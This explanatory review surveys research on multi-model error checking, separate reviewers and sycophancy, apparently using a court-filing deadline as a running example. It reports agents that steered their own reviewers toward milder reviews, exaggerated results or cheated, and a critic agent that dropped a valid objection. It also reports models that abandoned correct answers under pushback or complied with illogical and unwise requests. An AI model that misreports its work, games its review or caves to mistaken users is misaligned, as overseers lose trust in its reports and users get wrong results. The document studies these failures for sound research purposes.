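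The correlation between pairs of models does not determine β. Suppose three models each miss two of four questions. If they miss questions 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 1 and 4 respectively, all three fail together on question 1. If they miss 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 2 and 3, they never all fail together. Each pair shares exactly one error in both cases, so the pairwise correlations are the same. A developer therefore has to measure β directly, on questions with known answers.

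Chen did so for a large group of models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and found what look like opposite patterns in mathematics and science:

- **Mathematics:** On 330 competition problems, all 67 models were wrong on 17, or 5.2%. No selection scheme could have exceeded 94.8%, and the best single model scored 83.6%.
- **Science:** On 130 graduate-level questions from GPQA, there was none that all 52 models got wrong. The best model scored 84.6%, so in principle a perfect selector could have gained 15.4 points.

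The difference comes from the answer format. The mathematics problems were open-ended, while the science questions had four options each. With 52 models, at least one will nearly always pick the right letter, if only by luck. When Chen removed the options from 79 of the science questions, every model missed the same 10 (12.7%). In multiple-choice form, at least one model had answered each of the 79 correctly.

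The perfect selector's score on the multiple-choice version partly reflects lucky guesses, which a real selector could not tell apart from knowledge. Chen tried four learned routers on an easier mix of tests, and none reliably beat the best single model. The estimates of β are rough because they rest on few questions. For mathematics, the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%.

### Wrong answers that scatter and wrong answers that coincide

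Models can all be wrong and still disagree, so a person who relies on agreement is misled only when the models give the same wrong answer. This is less likely when there are many possible answers.

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) tested four models from different developers, each working alone, and found that all four gave the same wrong answer on 0.4% of competition maths problems, 3.0% of GPQA questions and 14.3% of MMLU-Pro questions. All four models failed many of the same maths problems, but their wrong answers tended to differ, so agreement on a maths answer is good evidence that it is correct.

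The figures for the multiple-choice tests are less certain. Liu's panel got only 46% of the MMLU-Pro questions right, although one of its members, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 85% on a sample from the same test in Chen's experiments. A fault in how Liu's system read or marked the answers could have created some of the apparent shared errors. Liu attributes the high MMLU-Pro figure to the ten-option format, but that can't fully explain it, since GPQA has only four options and a much lower figure.

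Models asked for citations have no list of options to choose from, and agreement between them is strong evidence that a cited work is real. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for scholarly references and searched for each one in three databases. Depending on the model, the search failed to confirm between 11.4% and 56.8% of the references. When at least three models named the same work, it was real 95.6% of the time. When the same prompt produced a work in at least two separate runs, it was real 88.9% of the time.

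Three models naming the same court decision would likewise be a good sign that it exists, though Naser did not test legal citations. If only one model names a decision, that is weak evidence that the model invented it, because several models are most likely to name the same work when it is famous, and a real but minor ruling might appear in only one model's list.

Different models sometimes invent the same thing. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined code in the programming language Rust that referred to components that don't exist. It found that 55% of the invented module names came from more than one model, compared with 25% of the other inventions. The researchers suspect that gaps in the training data lead different models to make similar mistakes.

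Numerical estimates can share a bias even if no two are identical. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open models for rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. All 15 tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. Averaging 30 answers from one model reduced its error by a median of only 1.7%, whereas unbiased, independent answers would have reduced it by 74% to 79%. Mixing models helped somewhat, but none of the 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than combined answers from the best model alone.

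### When one model keeps giving the same answer

Some systems measure confidence by how often repeated samples from one model agree. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested this measure with 265,000 samples from three sizes of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The model answered each question 50 times, and Ding checked whether the most common answer was more likely to be right when a larger share of the samples gave it.

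For the largest version, at least 80% of the samples agreed in 77% of the GPQA cases. The majority answer was right in 52% of those cases, compared with 48% of all cases, so strong agreement added very little information. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached 80% agreement less often, but its majority answer was right 64% of the time when it did. Across all the comparisons, agreement was only weakly associated with correctness.

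Some of the agreement came from an option's position in the list. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, the largest version's majority answer had the same content as before on only 56% of them.

Ding also made a small comparison across developers. On 14 of 46 science questions, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, and on 10 of those (71%) they chose the same wrong option. The expected rate, given each model's preferences among the options, was 38%. With the stronger Claude Opus 4.7, the count was 6 of 12, which could be chance. Ding notes that a few GPQA questions appear ambiguous or have a wrong answer key, which would make the models' agreement look worse than it is.

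Newer models are also wrong on many questions they answer consistently. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026), models answered each multiple-choice question eight times, with the options reordered. GPT-6.1-sol gave the same answer every time on 80.9% of questions and was right on 78.5% of those. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and a DeepSeek model, consistent answers were right 79% to 81% of the time. Ding used different questions, so the numbers don't show how much models have improved since GPT-4.1.

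### Disagreement as a warning

A second model can raise doubts about an answer that the first one gives with confidence. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measure this with cross-model perplexity. The second model reads the question and the first model's answer. At each token of the answer, it assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. For an answer of *T* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_T, the score is

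exp(−(log *p*₁ + … + log *p*_T)/*T*)

A one-token answer scores 1.25 if the second model assigns it a probability of 0.8, and 100 if the probability is 0.01. In one example, Llama-3-8B confidently gave 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War. The correct year is 1941, and Qwen2.5-7B assigned 1942 a low probability, which flagged the error.

The researchers judged the method by the chance that it scores a random wrong answer higher than a random right one, so 0.5 means no information and 1 means perfect separation. On academic questions, cross-model perplexity averaged 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. On school maths its lead was smaller, at 0.62 against 0.58, and on trivia without a supporting text it did slightly worse, at 0.75 against 0.78. It can fail completely when both models lack the same knowledge. For one pair of models with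 similar accuracy, it scored 0.42, worse than guessing.

Having the second model write its own answer and comparing the two answers worked at least as well as cross-model perplexity. Among pairs of models with a clear difference in accuracy, it scored 0.76 on academic questions, against 0.75 for perplexity, and 0.90 on school maths, against 0.62. Perplexity takes less computation, since the second model only has to read the first model's answer. The seven models tested had between 270 million and 8 billion parameters and came out between 2023 and 2025, so the results may not apply to leading models. The signal may be weaker in those models if, as Kim and colleagues found, more accurate models share more of their errors.

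A second model seems most useful when the first model keeps giving the same wrong answer. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) studied five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks with long answers. When a model kept giving the same answer, other models disagreed more often if that answer was wrong.

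The worked case shows that disagreement is better evidence than agreement, because correlated errors make agreement less reassuring but don't weaken the warning from disagreement. Before any comparison, the first model's answer has a 20% chance of being wrong. Agreement lowers that chance to 9% when errors are correlated, but would lower it to 2% if they were independent. The correlated pair disagrees on 208 questions, and the first model is wrong on 128 of them, or 62%, compared with 54% of disagreements if errors were independent.

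Models disagree less often when their errors are correlated. Disagreement exposes 187 of the first model's 200 errors if errors are independent, but 128 if they are correlated. With the classifiers that Gorbett and colleagues trained, disagreement exposed about 40% of the more accurate model's errors. A system that checks answers only when its models disagree would miss the rest.

Disagreement also doesn't reveal which model is wrong. If the first model is wrong 5% of the time and the second 40%, with independent errors and four answer options, the first is wrong in only about 10% of their disagreements. A much weaker second model would raise many false alarms, so disagreement is most useful as a warning when the two models are about equally accurate.

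Outside evidence can test an answer that no model disputes. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical questions on which all eight candidate answers agreed. On the hardest set, 79% of these unanimous answers were wrong. The researchers then retrieved evidence against each unanimous answer and asked again. Across three sets of questions, 14.0% to 26.5% of wrong answers changed, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of right ones. A change was therefore a useful warning, but the test missed roughly three quarters or more of the wrong answers.

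In the court-filing case, several models might all accept 21 March because they all read the same mistaken message from the user. Their agreement would add almost no evidence for that date, even if the models came from different developers and had learned from different text.

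## What makes a separate reviewer catch more errors?

A separate reviewer seems to catch more errors when it has evidence to check the work against and knows what to look for. A reviewer from another model family can find errors that the model that did the work misses, though it may simply be a better reviewer. Using a fresh session of the same model as the reviewer has made little measurable difference. Few experiments vary these factors one at a time, so the size of each effect is uncertain.

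### A fresh session with the same model

A model that reviews its draft in the same conversation sees the reasoning behind it, and models tend to overlook errors in text marked as their own. A fresh session that contains only the finished work removes both influences. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) measured how much using a fresh session helps and the effect of switching to another model.

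Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work in Korean: ten short programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. It then inserted one error of each of five kinds into every piece, such as a wrong fact, an internal contradiction or a missing function, for a total of 150 errors. Song compared ten review methods by running each one three times on every piece, for 900 reviews. The results cover 856 of them, because 14 calls failed and 30 records were of uncertain origin.

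Song scored each review by F1, which combines precision (the share of the reviewer's findings that match a planted error) and recall (the share of planted errors that the reviewer found).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a reviewer reports six problems in a piece with five planted errors, and two of the six match, its precision is 33%, its recall is 40% and its F1 is 36%. A reviewer that objected to every line would have perfect recall but very low precision, so its F1 would also be low.

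The table shows eight of the ten arrangements. Each figure is an average over many reviews, so the F1 column can't be calculated exactly from the other two.

| Reviewer | What it saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, same session | Whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Claude, same session, second review | Whole conversation | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Claude, fresh session | Request and work | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
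| Claude, fresh session | Work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Request and work | 28.6% | 38.4% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Work only | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Work only | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Work only | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |

Claude scored 1.5 points higher when reviewing in a fresh session with only the work than in self-review, a difference that could easily be chance. That setup also hid the original request, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the conversation. When Claude got the request in a fresh session, it scored 23.8%, below self-review, but it was also running in a different role, as a helper to a main program. Only the second review in the same session differed significantly from the work-only session, and it did worse, so asking a model to look again in the same conversation is a poor use of an extra call.

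*Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) also found no benefit from a separate reviewer that used the same model as the code's author. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 77% of 105 programming problems whether it had no review, criticised its own code, or revised its code after a second instance reviewed it. With two separate reviewers, it solved 75%.

### A different model

GPT-5.4 had the highest F1 in Song's experiment, but its lead of about four points over Claude's work-only review was not statistically significant. The benefit of using a different model was clearer when Song combined two reviews. In the first run, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85 (56.7%). Two fresh reviews by Claude together found 64 (42.7%). Each pair used two review calls, though not necessarily the same number of tokens.

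That 14-point gain is statistically significant, but it may have come from GPT-5.4 being better at this task rather than from its different point of view. Song tested this by comparing the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews on the 29 pieces where no call had failed. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a 4.1-point gap that could be due to chance. Two GPT-5.4 reviews therefore did roughly ten points better than two Claude reviews, without any mixing of models. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because replacing the reviewer changed both its point of view and its ability.

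Different models may notice different errors. Two Claude sessions shared 52% of the errors that either found, while Claude and another model shared 37% to 46%. But models that find different numbers of errors will overlap less anyway, so this is only suggestive.

The comparison has several other weaknesses:

- **Variation between runs.** Claude's three work-only runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors. Depending on which runs Song combined, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors and Claude pairs found 30.0% to 42.7%. The reported figures are the highest in each range.
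- **Language.** A program matched findings to planted errors partly by Korean keywords, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first run were in English. The program may have missed some correct findings by Claude.
- **Real errors that nobody planted.** If a reviewer found a genuine mistake outside the list of 150, it counted as a false alarm.

A weaker model from another developer offered no clear advantage. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 27.0% when it saw only the work and 24.0% when it also saw the request, no better than Claude reviewing its own work. The type of work seemed to matter too. On programs, Claude's work-only review scored 40.7% and GPT-5.4 scored at most 37.2%. On tutorials, every reviewer from another developer beat every version of Claude, and the best scored 42.1% against 24.5%. Song did not test these differences for statistical significance.

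A reviewer from another model family also has its own gaps in knowledge. Song sorted 1,995 false alarms by keyword and attributed 187 to such gaps. In 136 of those, the reviewer apparently objected that a real tool or feature did not exist. In the court-filing case, a reviewer that had never come across one of the two genuine decisions might likewise call it invented, and an assistant that trusted the reviewer would delete a good citation. A second model's doubt about a citation is therefore a reason to look it up before deciding whether to remove it.

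### Checking one claim at a time

A reviewer that reads a long answer and gives a single verdict can easily miss one false sentence among many true ones. Many systems therefore split the answer into claims and check each one separately. Separate checks also show the author which sentence to change.

Small error rates add up over a long answer. If each claim has a 95% chance of being true and errors are independent, an answer with 20 claims has a 36% chance of being entirely true (0.95²⁰). The checker's mistakes add up in the same way. If it wrongly rejects 3% of true claims, it will raise at least one false alarm in 46% of answers that contain 20 true claims (1 − 0.97²⁰). A system that rewrites the whole answer after any objection would therefore rewrite nearly half of the 20-claim drafts that had no errors. A better rule is to change only the disputed claim, after a second check.

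### Hiding the draft from the checker

A checker that sees the draft may judge whether the draft makes sense instead of whether the evidence supports it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MARCH*, call this confirmation bias and try to prevent it by withholding the draft. Their system is for questions that a model must answer from a set of documents. One model plays three roles:

1. The Solver reads the question and the documents and writes an answer.
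2. The Proposer reads only the answer. For each important number in it, it writes a question to which that number is the correct reply.
3. The Checker gets the questions and the documents, but neither the Solver's answer nor the Proposer's numbers. It looks up each reply, states its evidence, and writes "Cannot answer" if the documents don't contain the information.

The system then compares the two sets of numbers. In one example, the Solver wrote that 89% of patients with a form of parkinsonism found in Guadeloupe had cortical myoclonus, a type of muscle jerk. The Proposer asked what percentage of patients had it. Because the Checker didn't know the draft's figure, it couldn't simply agree and had to find one in the medical abstracts.

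Chain-of-Verification also hides the draft, but its answers come from the model's memory, whereas the Checker's come from documents.

MARCH uses these checks to train the model, not to review each answer before a user sees it. An answer scores 0 if every number matches and −1 if any number differs. A single mistake by the Checker would therefore penalise a correct answer, so the Checker answers each question several times and its most common reply counts. Average accuracy over seven tests rose from 39.8% before training to 61.3% with this all-or-nothing score, compared with 55.5% when the penalty was proportional to the number of errors.

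The model was Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. On four sets of tasks, including summaries and answers to questions, the average share of responses consistent with the evidence rose from 55% to 75%. On another test, FACTS Grounding, it rose from 57% to between 80% and 85%, depending on the training data. These figures are probably a little too high, because Li and colleagues saved many versions of the model during training and reported the one with the best average on these same tests.

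The results also don't prove that hiding the draft caused the gain. Li and colleagues did not train a version whose Checker could see the Solver's answer, so the same gain might have come from any check against the documents. They also did not measure how many errors a blind checker would catch in a finished product.

The training also led the Proposer to ask fewer questions over time, which reduced the chance of a mismatch without making the answers more accurate. Telling it to ask at least three questions largely stopped the decline.

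The design also has a limit that no amount of training would remove. The questions come from the draft, so the Checker never looks for anything the draft left out. In the court-filing case, the Proposer might ask what year the court decided the third case. The Checker would search the documents, find nothing and correctly write "Cannot answer". But the assistant's reply did not mention the deadline, so the Proposer would not ask about it and the Checker would miss the error. Catching it requires a separate question about the order.

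### Several checkers for each claim

*MAD-Fact* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a group of agents instead of a single checker to measure how accurate long answers are. A Clerk splits the answer into claims. A Jury of agents with different professional roles searches for evidence and debates whether each claim is true. A Judge then combines the jurors' opinions into a verdict of true or false.

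Ning and colleagues report that the system beat SAFE and FIRE, two earlier fact-checkers that each use one model, on several sets of long answers. This supports using more than one checker, but the checkers might do as well by voting without debate, since voting alone has usually matched debate on questions with short answers.

Ning and colleagues weight each claim by its importance when scoring errors, and their scores had a correlation of 0.70 with human judgements. Suppose someone asks which ethnic minority in China is the largest and what its culture is like. One assistant correctly names the Zhuang but says they number more than 18 million instead of more than 19 million. Another names the Han, who are the majority. Each answer contains one false claim, but the second is much worse because it gets the main point wrong. In a legal answer, an invented decision should likewise count for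 more than a misspelt party name. A reviewer with limited time could use such weights to decide what to check first.

### Dividing access to the sources

Checking whether a claim has support requires the sources, but checking whether the text is clear on its own may work better without them, because a reviewer who has read them may fill gaps in the argument from memory. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a document-writing system that gives these two checks to different agents.

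| Agent | What it sees | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Composer | Task and sources | Writes and revises the draft |
| Corroborator | Draft and sources | Checks that the sources support each claim |
| Critic | Draft and task, but no sources | Judges whether the draft is clear, complete and convincing |

The system enforces the separation in code. The Critic has no function for retrieving the sources, so it cannot read them even if its instructions change or another agent tells it to. This is more dependable than instructing an agent in a prompt not to read them.

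The Corroborator judged 52% of drafts across 474 tasks to contain fabrication. Successful projects took an average of 4.3 rounds, and their quality scores rose by 79% between the first draft and the last. One task was to review a body of research using only raw search transcripts, which did not contain enough material. The system tried to invent the missing content in early drafts, but over five rounds it moved to declining the task and proposing alternatives. This is a valuable result for a system prone to fabrication, because it abstained without being explicitly told to.

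These figures can't show that dividing access improved the system, because there was no comparison group in which every agent saw everything, and all the agents came from one model family, Claude 4.5. The rise in quality scores is partly built in, because the system keeps revising until the Critic's score passes a threshold, typically 85. The 52% is the Corroborator's own verdict, so it might reflect bad drafts, an overly strict checker or both.

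In Song's experiment, withholding the user's request from the reviewer raised F1 by 2.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and made no difference for GPT-5.4. Song suggests that a reviewer without the request has to look for faults in the work itself instead of checking it against the requirements. The experiment did not test whether the gains were more than chance. Hiding information can also prevent a reviewer from seeing an error. In the court-filing case, the error is a mismatch between the user's message and the court's order, so the reviewer needs to see both. To catch blind compliance in general, the reviewer has to know what the user asked for, because the request itself may be the problem.

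### Critics that give way

A reviewer can be wrong too, so some systems add a critic that checks the review. Qiu and Gill tested such a system with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role. A main agent writes code, a reviewer lists its faults, and a critic challenges the list. The main agent edits the code only after the reviewer and critic agree or reach the limit of five rounds.

They compared it with simpler arrangements and with MARS, in which three reviewers work separately and a fourth agent merges their reports. The tests were 105 programming problems, 100 real code changes that human reviewers had commented on, and 500 real software faults. For the code changes, another model matched the agents' comments to the human ones, and the score is the F1 computed from those matches.

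| Method | Programming problems solved | Match with human reviews (F1) | Software faults fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 77% | – | 71.6% |
| One reviewer | 77% | 0.495 | – |
| Two reviewers | 75% | 0.503 | – |
| MARS | 82% | 0.501 | 72.6% |
| Reviewer and critic | 87% | 0.457 | 75.2% |
| Reviewer and critic who must cite code | – | 0.533 | – |

The reviewer and critic did best on the programming problems but worst at reviewing code changes. The transcripts suggest why the reviews were poor. In one transcript, the reviewer reported a real fault along with several vague worries. The critic agreed with all of them and added another speculative one, and the judge marked three of the final five comments as fabricated.

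In the other case, the reviewer approved a faulty change and the critic correctly objected. The reviewer replied confidently without citing any code, and the critic withdrew its objection, so the final review omitted a real fault. Qiu and Gill call this false consensus. Debating models show the same kind of conformity, but here a single other agent is enough to cause it. To a developer who sees only the final review, two agents would appear to have checked the code and found nothing.

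Qiu and Gill then changed the prompts so that a confident tone could no longer settle a dispute. The critic now chooses one of three responses: it agrees, it disagrees and cites code that contradicts the reviewer, or it raises a concern it cannot support with code. If the critic cites code, the reviewer has to revise its point. If the critic only raises a concern, the reviewer has to find code that confirms or refutes the fault. This raised F1 from 0.457 to 0.533 without adding an agent. But they wrote the new prompts after studying failures on the same 100 code changes, so the gain may be smaller on new ones.

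With the reviewer and critic, the system fixed 18 more of the 500 software faults than Claude did alone. In one case, the critic noticed that the reviewer had looked for the fault in the wrong place, and the system found the cause, which both other methods had missed. In another, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called a certain function separately. Nobody had asked for that function, but the critic did not object, and the main agent added it. The longer repair failed its tests, while Claude's shorter, unreviewed repair had passed. This false reversal was slightly unusual because the reviewer's question was reasonable and the mistake was to act on it.

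The reviewer and critic used about 4.5 times as many tokens as Claude working alone on these faults. Qiu and Gill did not test how many faults Claude could repair alone if it used the same number of tokens on several independent attempts, so that approach might have produced more than the 18 extra repairs.

### Reviewers that believe the write-up

In most experiments the reviewer gets only the work. In practice it often gets the author's description of the work as well, which may be misleading. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes what happened when Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 reviewed the work of other Claude instances on long and difficult projects. Separate reviewers helped, in Greenblatt's experience, and often pointed out that a write-up greatly exaggerated the results. But four problems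 kept coming back:

- When an agent started its own reviewer, it sometimes gave instructions that led to a milder review.
- Write-ups sometimes persuaded reviewers that an agent had achieved something it had not. Occasionally this happened even when the reviewer had instructions to look for the exact kind of cheating involved.
- A reviewer's rating could be a poor guide to real progress, partly because runs that cheated and exaggerated looked better.
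- Reviewers were much more likely to miss cheating if nobody told them to look for it and what kind to expect.

These are one person's observations, mostly on tasks near the limit of what the models could do, and Greenblatt did not count how often each problem occurred. Newer models may behave differently. Still, Greenblatt identifies a weakness that experiments with planted errors can't reveal, because planted errors don't come with an explanation of why they are acceptable.

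Whether a model reports a fault can depend on what it is asked. Greenblatt had agents build a set of questions that each required several steps, but in the first version the questions gave away the result of one step. When asked to show some of the data, the model presented a neat sample and mentioned no fault, but it identified the problem at once when asked whether it noticed any issues.

A broad request for faults can also mislead the reviewer. Greenblatt found that models sometimes take "look for issues" as a hint that there must be one, and one model kept asking where the issue was when there was none. Specific questions avoid both problems fairly well. A reviewer of the court filing could be asked whether each decision appears in the database, whether it supports the point it is cited for, and whether the user's dates match the order. Each question has a definite answer, and "no fault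 found" is an acceptable one. The system, rather than the agent whose work is under review, should set these questions, and the reviewer should read the sources before the agent's account of them.

### Microsoft's Critique

Researcher, an agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot, searches the web and a company's own files and writes long reports. With Critique, a feature added in March 2026, GPT drafts the report and Claude reviews it, according to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*. Critique is the default when Anthropic's models are available to the user.

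In *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, Microsoft employee gauravanand (2026) describes a process in which Claude reviews a report drafted by GPT. Claude checks whether the sources are reputable, whether the report fully answers the request, and whether every key claim has a precise citation to a reliable source, then produces an improved version. This makes Claude partly a second author, although the stated aim is to avoid this. The announcement mentions no step in which GPT can respond to Claude's changes, so if Claude wrongly removes a correct claim, nothing in the described process would restore it.

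Microsoft tested Critique on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks in ten fields, including medicine and law. Each task has its own list of criteria, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 judged how well the reports met them. Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points higher than Perplexity Deep Research running on Claude Opus 4.6, the best system in the paper that introduced the test. Microsoft also reports this as a 13.88% difference, which implies scores of about 57 and 50.

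The 7.0 points can't be divided into accuracy and other qualities, because the announcement breaks down a different comparison. Against the single-model version of Researcher, Critique gained:

| Quality | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Breadth and depth of analysis | 3.33 |
| Presentation | 3.04 |
| Factual accuracy | 2.58 |

Citation quality also improved, but the announcement gives no figure for it. The three listed gains add up to 8.95, so they can't be parts of the 7.0. The 2.58 gain is the relevant one for confident fabrication, and it is statistically significant but the smallest of the three. The larger gains came in qualities that a reviewer can improve by adding missing material and reorganising the text. DRACO doesn't report how many false statements a reader would meet, so the 2.58 doesn't show how many fabrications the reviewer removed.

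Critique's lead over single-model Researcher was statistically significant in eight of the ten fields. The exceptions were academic questions and "needle in a haystack" questions, which presumably involve hard-to-find facts. Microsoft cites high variance in both. An assistant may also be most likely to invent a source in these two fields, so it would be useful to know whether Critique helps there.

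No comparison in the announcement isolates the reviewer's effect with compute held equal. Perplexity's product differs from Researcher in many ways besides lacking a reviewer. The single-model Researcher is a closer match, but Critique adds a second pass to it. The improvement could come from Claude's different training, from Claude being better at editing reports, or just from the extra pass. To tell these apart, Microsoft would have to have GPT review its own draft in a fresh session with the same number of tokens, and have Claude both write and review a report. Song's result suggests why these tests matter, since a mixed pair clearly beat two reviews by the weaker model but not two by the stronger one.

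### Council

Researcher's other new mode, Council, leaves the disagreement for the user to settle. A GPT model and a Claude model each write a complete report on the same question. A third model, acting as judge, then summarises where the reports agree, where they differ, and what each contains that the other lacks. Microsoft keeps both full reports available, so the user can check the summary against them. At launch, Council was open only to members of Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme.

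Council avoids two of the failures described above. Neither model reads the other's report, so neither can persuade the other to drop a correct answer, and no reviewer can overwrite a true claim. But the user has more to read and must decide which model is right. The summary may also miss a difference or make a small one look important, and points of agreement still need checking because different models often share errors. gauravanand reports no test results for Council, so there is no public measure of whether it helps people find mistakes.

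In the court-filing case, Council would probably expose the invented decision. One report might list three cases and the other only two of them, so the user would know which case to look up. Council is less certain to catch the deadline error, because if both models accepted 21 March from the user's message, the summary would show no difference.

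## Can internal review stop an assistant from giving in to mistaken or unwise requests?

Internal review can make an assistant much less likely to abandon correct work when a user objects, but it often makes the assistant worse at accepting valid corrections. The most detailed evidence comes from a method in which an agent writes down what it has checked before it reads the user's reply. This method helps little when the request was mistaken from the start, because the agent has no earlier assessment to return to. Prompts to reflect before acting partly help with such requests.

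### Four kinds of blind compliance

An assistant yields to pushback when it drops a correct answer because the user objects. In the court-filing case, it might point out that the order sets the deadline at 12 March, then apologise and agree when the user insists on 21 March. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) challenged three 2024 models' answers to maths and medical questions, using anything from a plain contradiction to one backed by an invented citation. The models switched from a right answer to a wrong one, or the reverse, in 58.19% of cases.

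That figure overstates the problem. Only 14.66% of all responses went from right to wrong, while about 43.5% went from wrong to right, which is what a user would want. *FIGS* (2026) criticises the test for counting both changes as sycophancy. But 14.66% is a share of all responses, so the models must have abandoned a larger share of the answers they initially got right.

An assistant accepts a false premise when it builds on a user's mistaken belief without mentioning the mistake, as when it prepares a filing for 21 March because the user has the date wrong. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) calls one version of this framing sycophancy, in which a model adopts the user's framing so uncritically that the user never gets to correct a flawed assumption. Some of the tasks in *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) work this way. The researchers tested nine models as computer-use agents,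 which operate a desktop with mouse and keyboard. Thirty of the 90 tasks were contradictory or impossible. One asked the agent to protect confidential files by changing their permissions to allow full access. On average, the models set out to do what they were told in 87.4% of these 30 tasks. Nearly half of the 30 were impossible, so this is only a rough measure of how often models accept a false premise.

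An illogical request is one that nobody can fulfil truthfully, such as a request to explain why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, a brand name for the same drug. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested models with one such request for each of 50 pairs of drug names. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied all 50 times. Llama3-70B refused most often, but only 21 times. Earlier tests had shown that these models could match the brand and generic names almost perfectly, so they complied despite having the knowledge to object.

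Finally, an agent may go ahead with a computer task that the context makes unwise. In another 30 of the tasks by Shayegani and colleagues, the instruction was harmless but something on the computer was harmful. For example, a user asks the agent to copy a text file into a comment under someone's post, but the file contains a threat. The models set out to do such tasks in 81.1% of cases. Across all 90 tasks, they set out to do the undesirable action in an average of 80.8% of cases and completed it in 41.3%. The researchers had refined the tasks in pilot runs until they reliably produced the failure, so these rates don't show how often the failure happens in ordinary use.

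### Why resisting and accepting criticism must be scored together

An assistant that never changed its mind would resist all mistaken pushback, but it would also ignore every real error a user pointed out. A test therefore has to count both false reversals, where mistaken criticism makes the assistant spoil correct work, and missed corrections, where the assistant keeps an error despite valid criticism. Sinha's *SycoBench-600* scores models on both by giving them wrong suggestions, which they should resist, and correct ones, which they should accept.

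Let *F* be the share of correct work that the assistant spoils after mistaken criticism, and *S* the share of errors that it fixes after valid criticism. Balanced accuracy combines the two:

balanced accuracy = ((1 − *F*) + *S*)/2

An assistant scores 50% whether it ignores all criticism (*F* = 0, *S* = 0) or gives in to all of it (*F* = 1, *S* = 1).

Balanced accuracy treats the two errors as equally common and equally costly, which they seldom are. If a share *q* of complaints is mistaken, the average cost per complaint is

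*q* × *c*₁ × *F* + (1 − *q*) × *c*₂ × (1 − *S*)

where *c*₁ is the cost of a false reversal and *c*₂ the cost of a missed correction. Suppose a method lowers *F* by 20 percentage points but also lowers *S* by 10. If the errors cost the same, the method pays off when more than a third of complaints are mistaken. If a missed correction costs five times as much, more than 71% of complaints have to be mistaken. Someone who has spotted a wrong court deadline would want an assistant that listens.

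### Recording the evidence before reading the complaint

An agent that judges its work after reading a complaint tends to discount the checks it has already made. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, proposes that the agent record what it believes, why, and how sure it is before it reads the user's reply. The idea comes from Annie Duke's book *Thinking in Bets*, which advises people to do the same before they learn how a decision turned out.

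Before each reply, the agent writes a private list of its main claims about the work. Each claim has a confidence between 0 and 1 and a note of the evidence, such as a passing test, or an admission that the agent hasn't checked. The agent also lists options it has already rejected, so that it doesn't go back to them. It then reads the reply, works out which claims the reply concerns, and follows a rule:

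| Recorded confidence | Vague complaint | Specific complaint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or higher | Keep the work and ask which case failed | Check the reported fault and revise only if the check confirms it |
| Below 0.5 | Ask one question before editing | Fix the disputed claim and leave the rest alone |

In one coding session, an agent had to make a program preserve cookies (small pieces of stored data) while logging in to a website. Its code passed all 153 hidden tests. The simulated user then complained that the cookie handling didn't seem right and told the agent to redo it. When the agent had kept no record of its confidence, it apologised, rewrote the file and broke three tests. When it had already recorded 0.95 confidence in the cookie handling, with a passing test as evidence, it kept the code, explained how it worked and asked which case needed changing.

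In patch review, an agent judges whether a fixed piece of code meets each of its requirements, and a user then complains without naming a failing case. Across five Gemini models, agents without a record reversed 12.2% of their correct "requirement met" verdicts (744 of 6,074), while agents with a record reversed 0.02% (1 of 6,130). Without the record, a complaint lowered confidence by about the same amount whether or not the code was right, so the drop did not help locate faults.

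A simple instruction achieves much of this improvement. In a separate comparison on the four smaller models, telling the agent to stand firm unless it got new evidence cut the average false-reversal rate on one set of patches from 11.4% to 1.9%, and the full method cut it to 0.7%. On the other set, the instruction cut the rate from 15.9% to 4.4%, and the full method cut it to 1.0%.

The 0.02% figure also doesn't measure missed corrections. On patch review with the record, Bui reports a balanced accuracy of 0.77 for the weakest model and 0.56 for the strongest. If false reversals were close to zero there too, the strongest model accepted only about one valid correction in nine. There is no matching figure for agents without a record, so it is unclear how much of this resistance the record caused.

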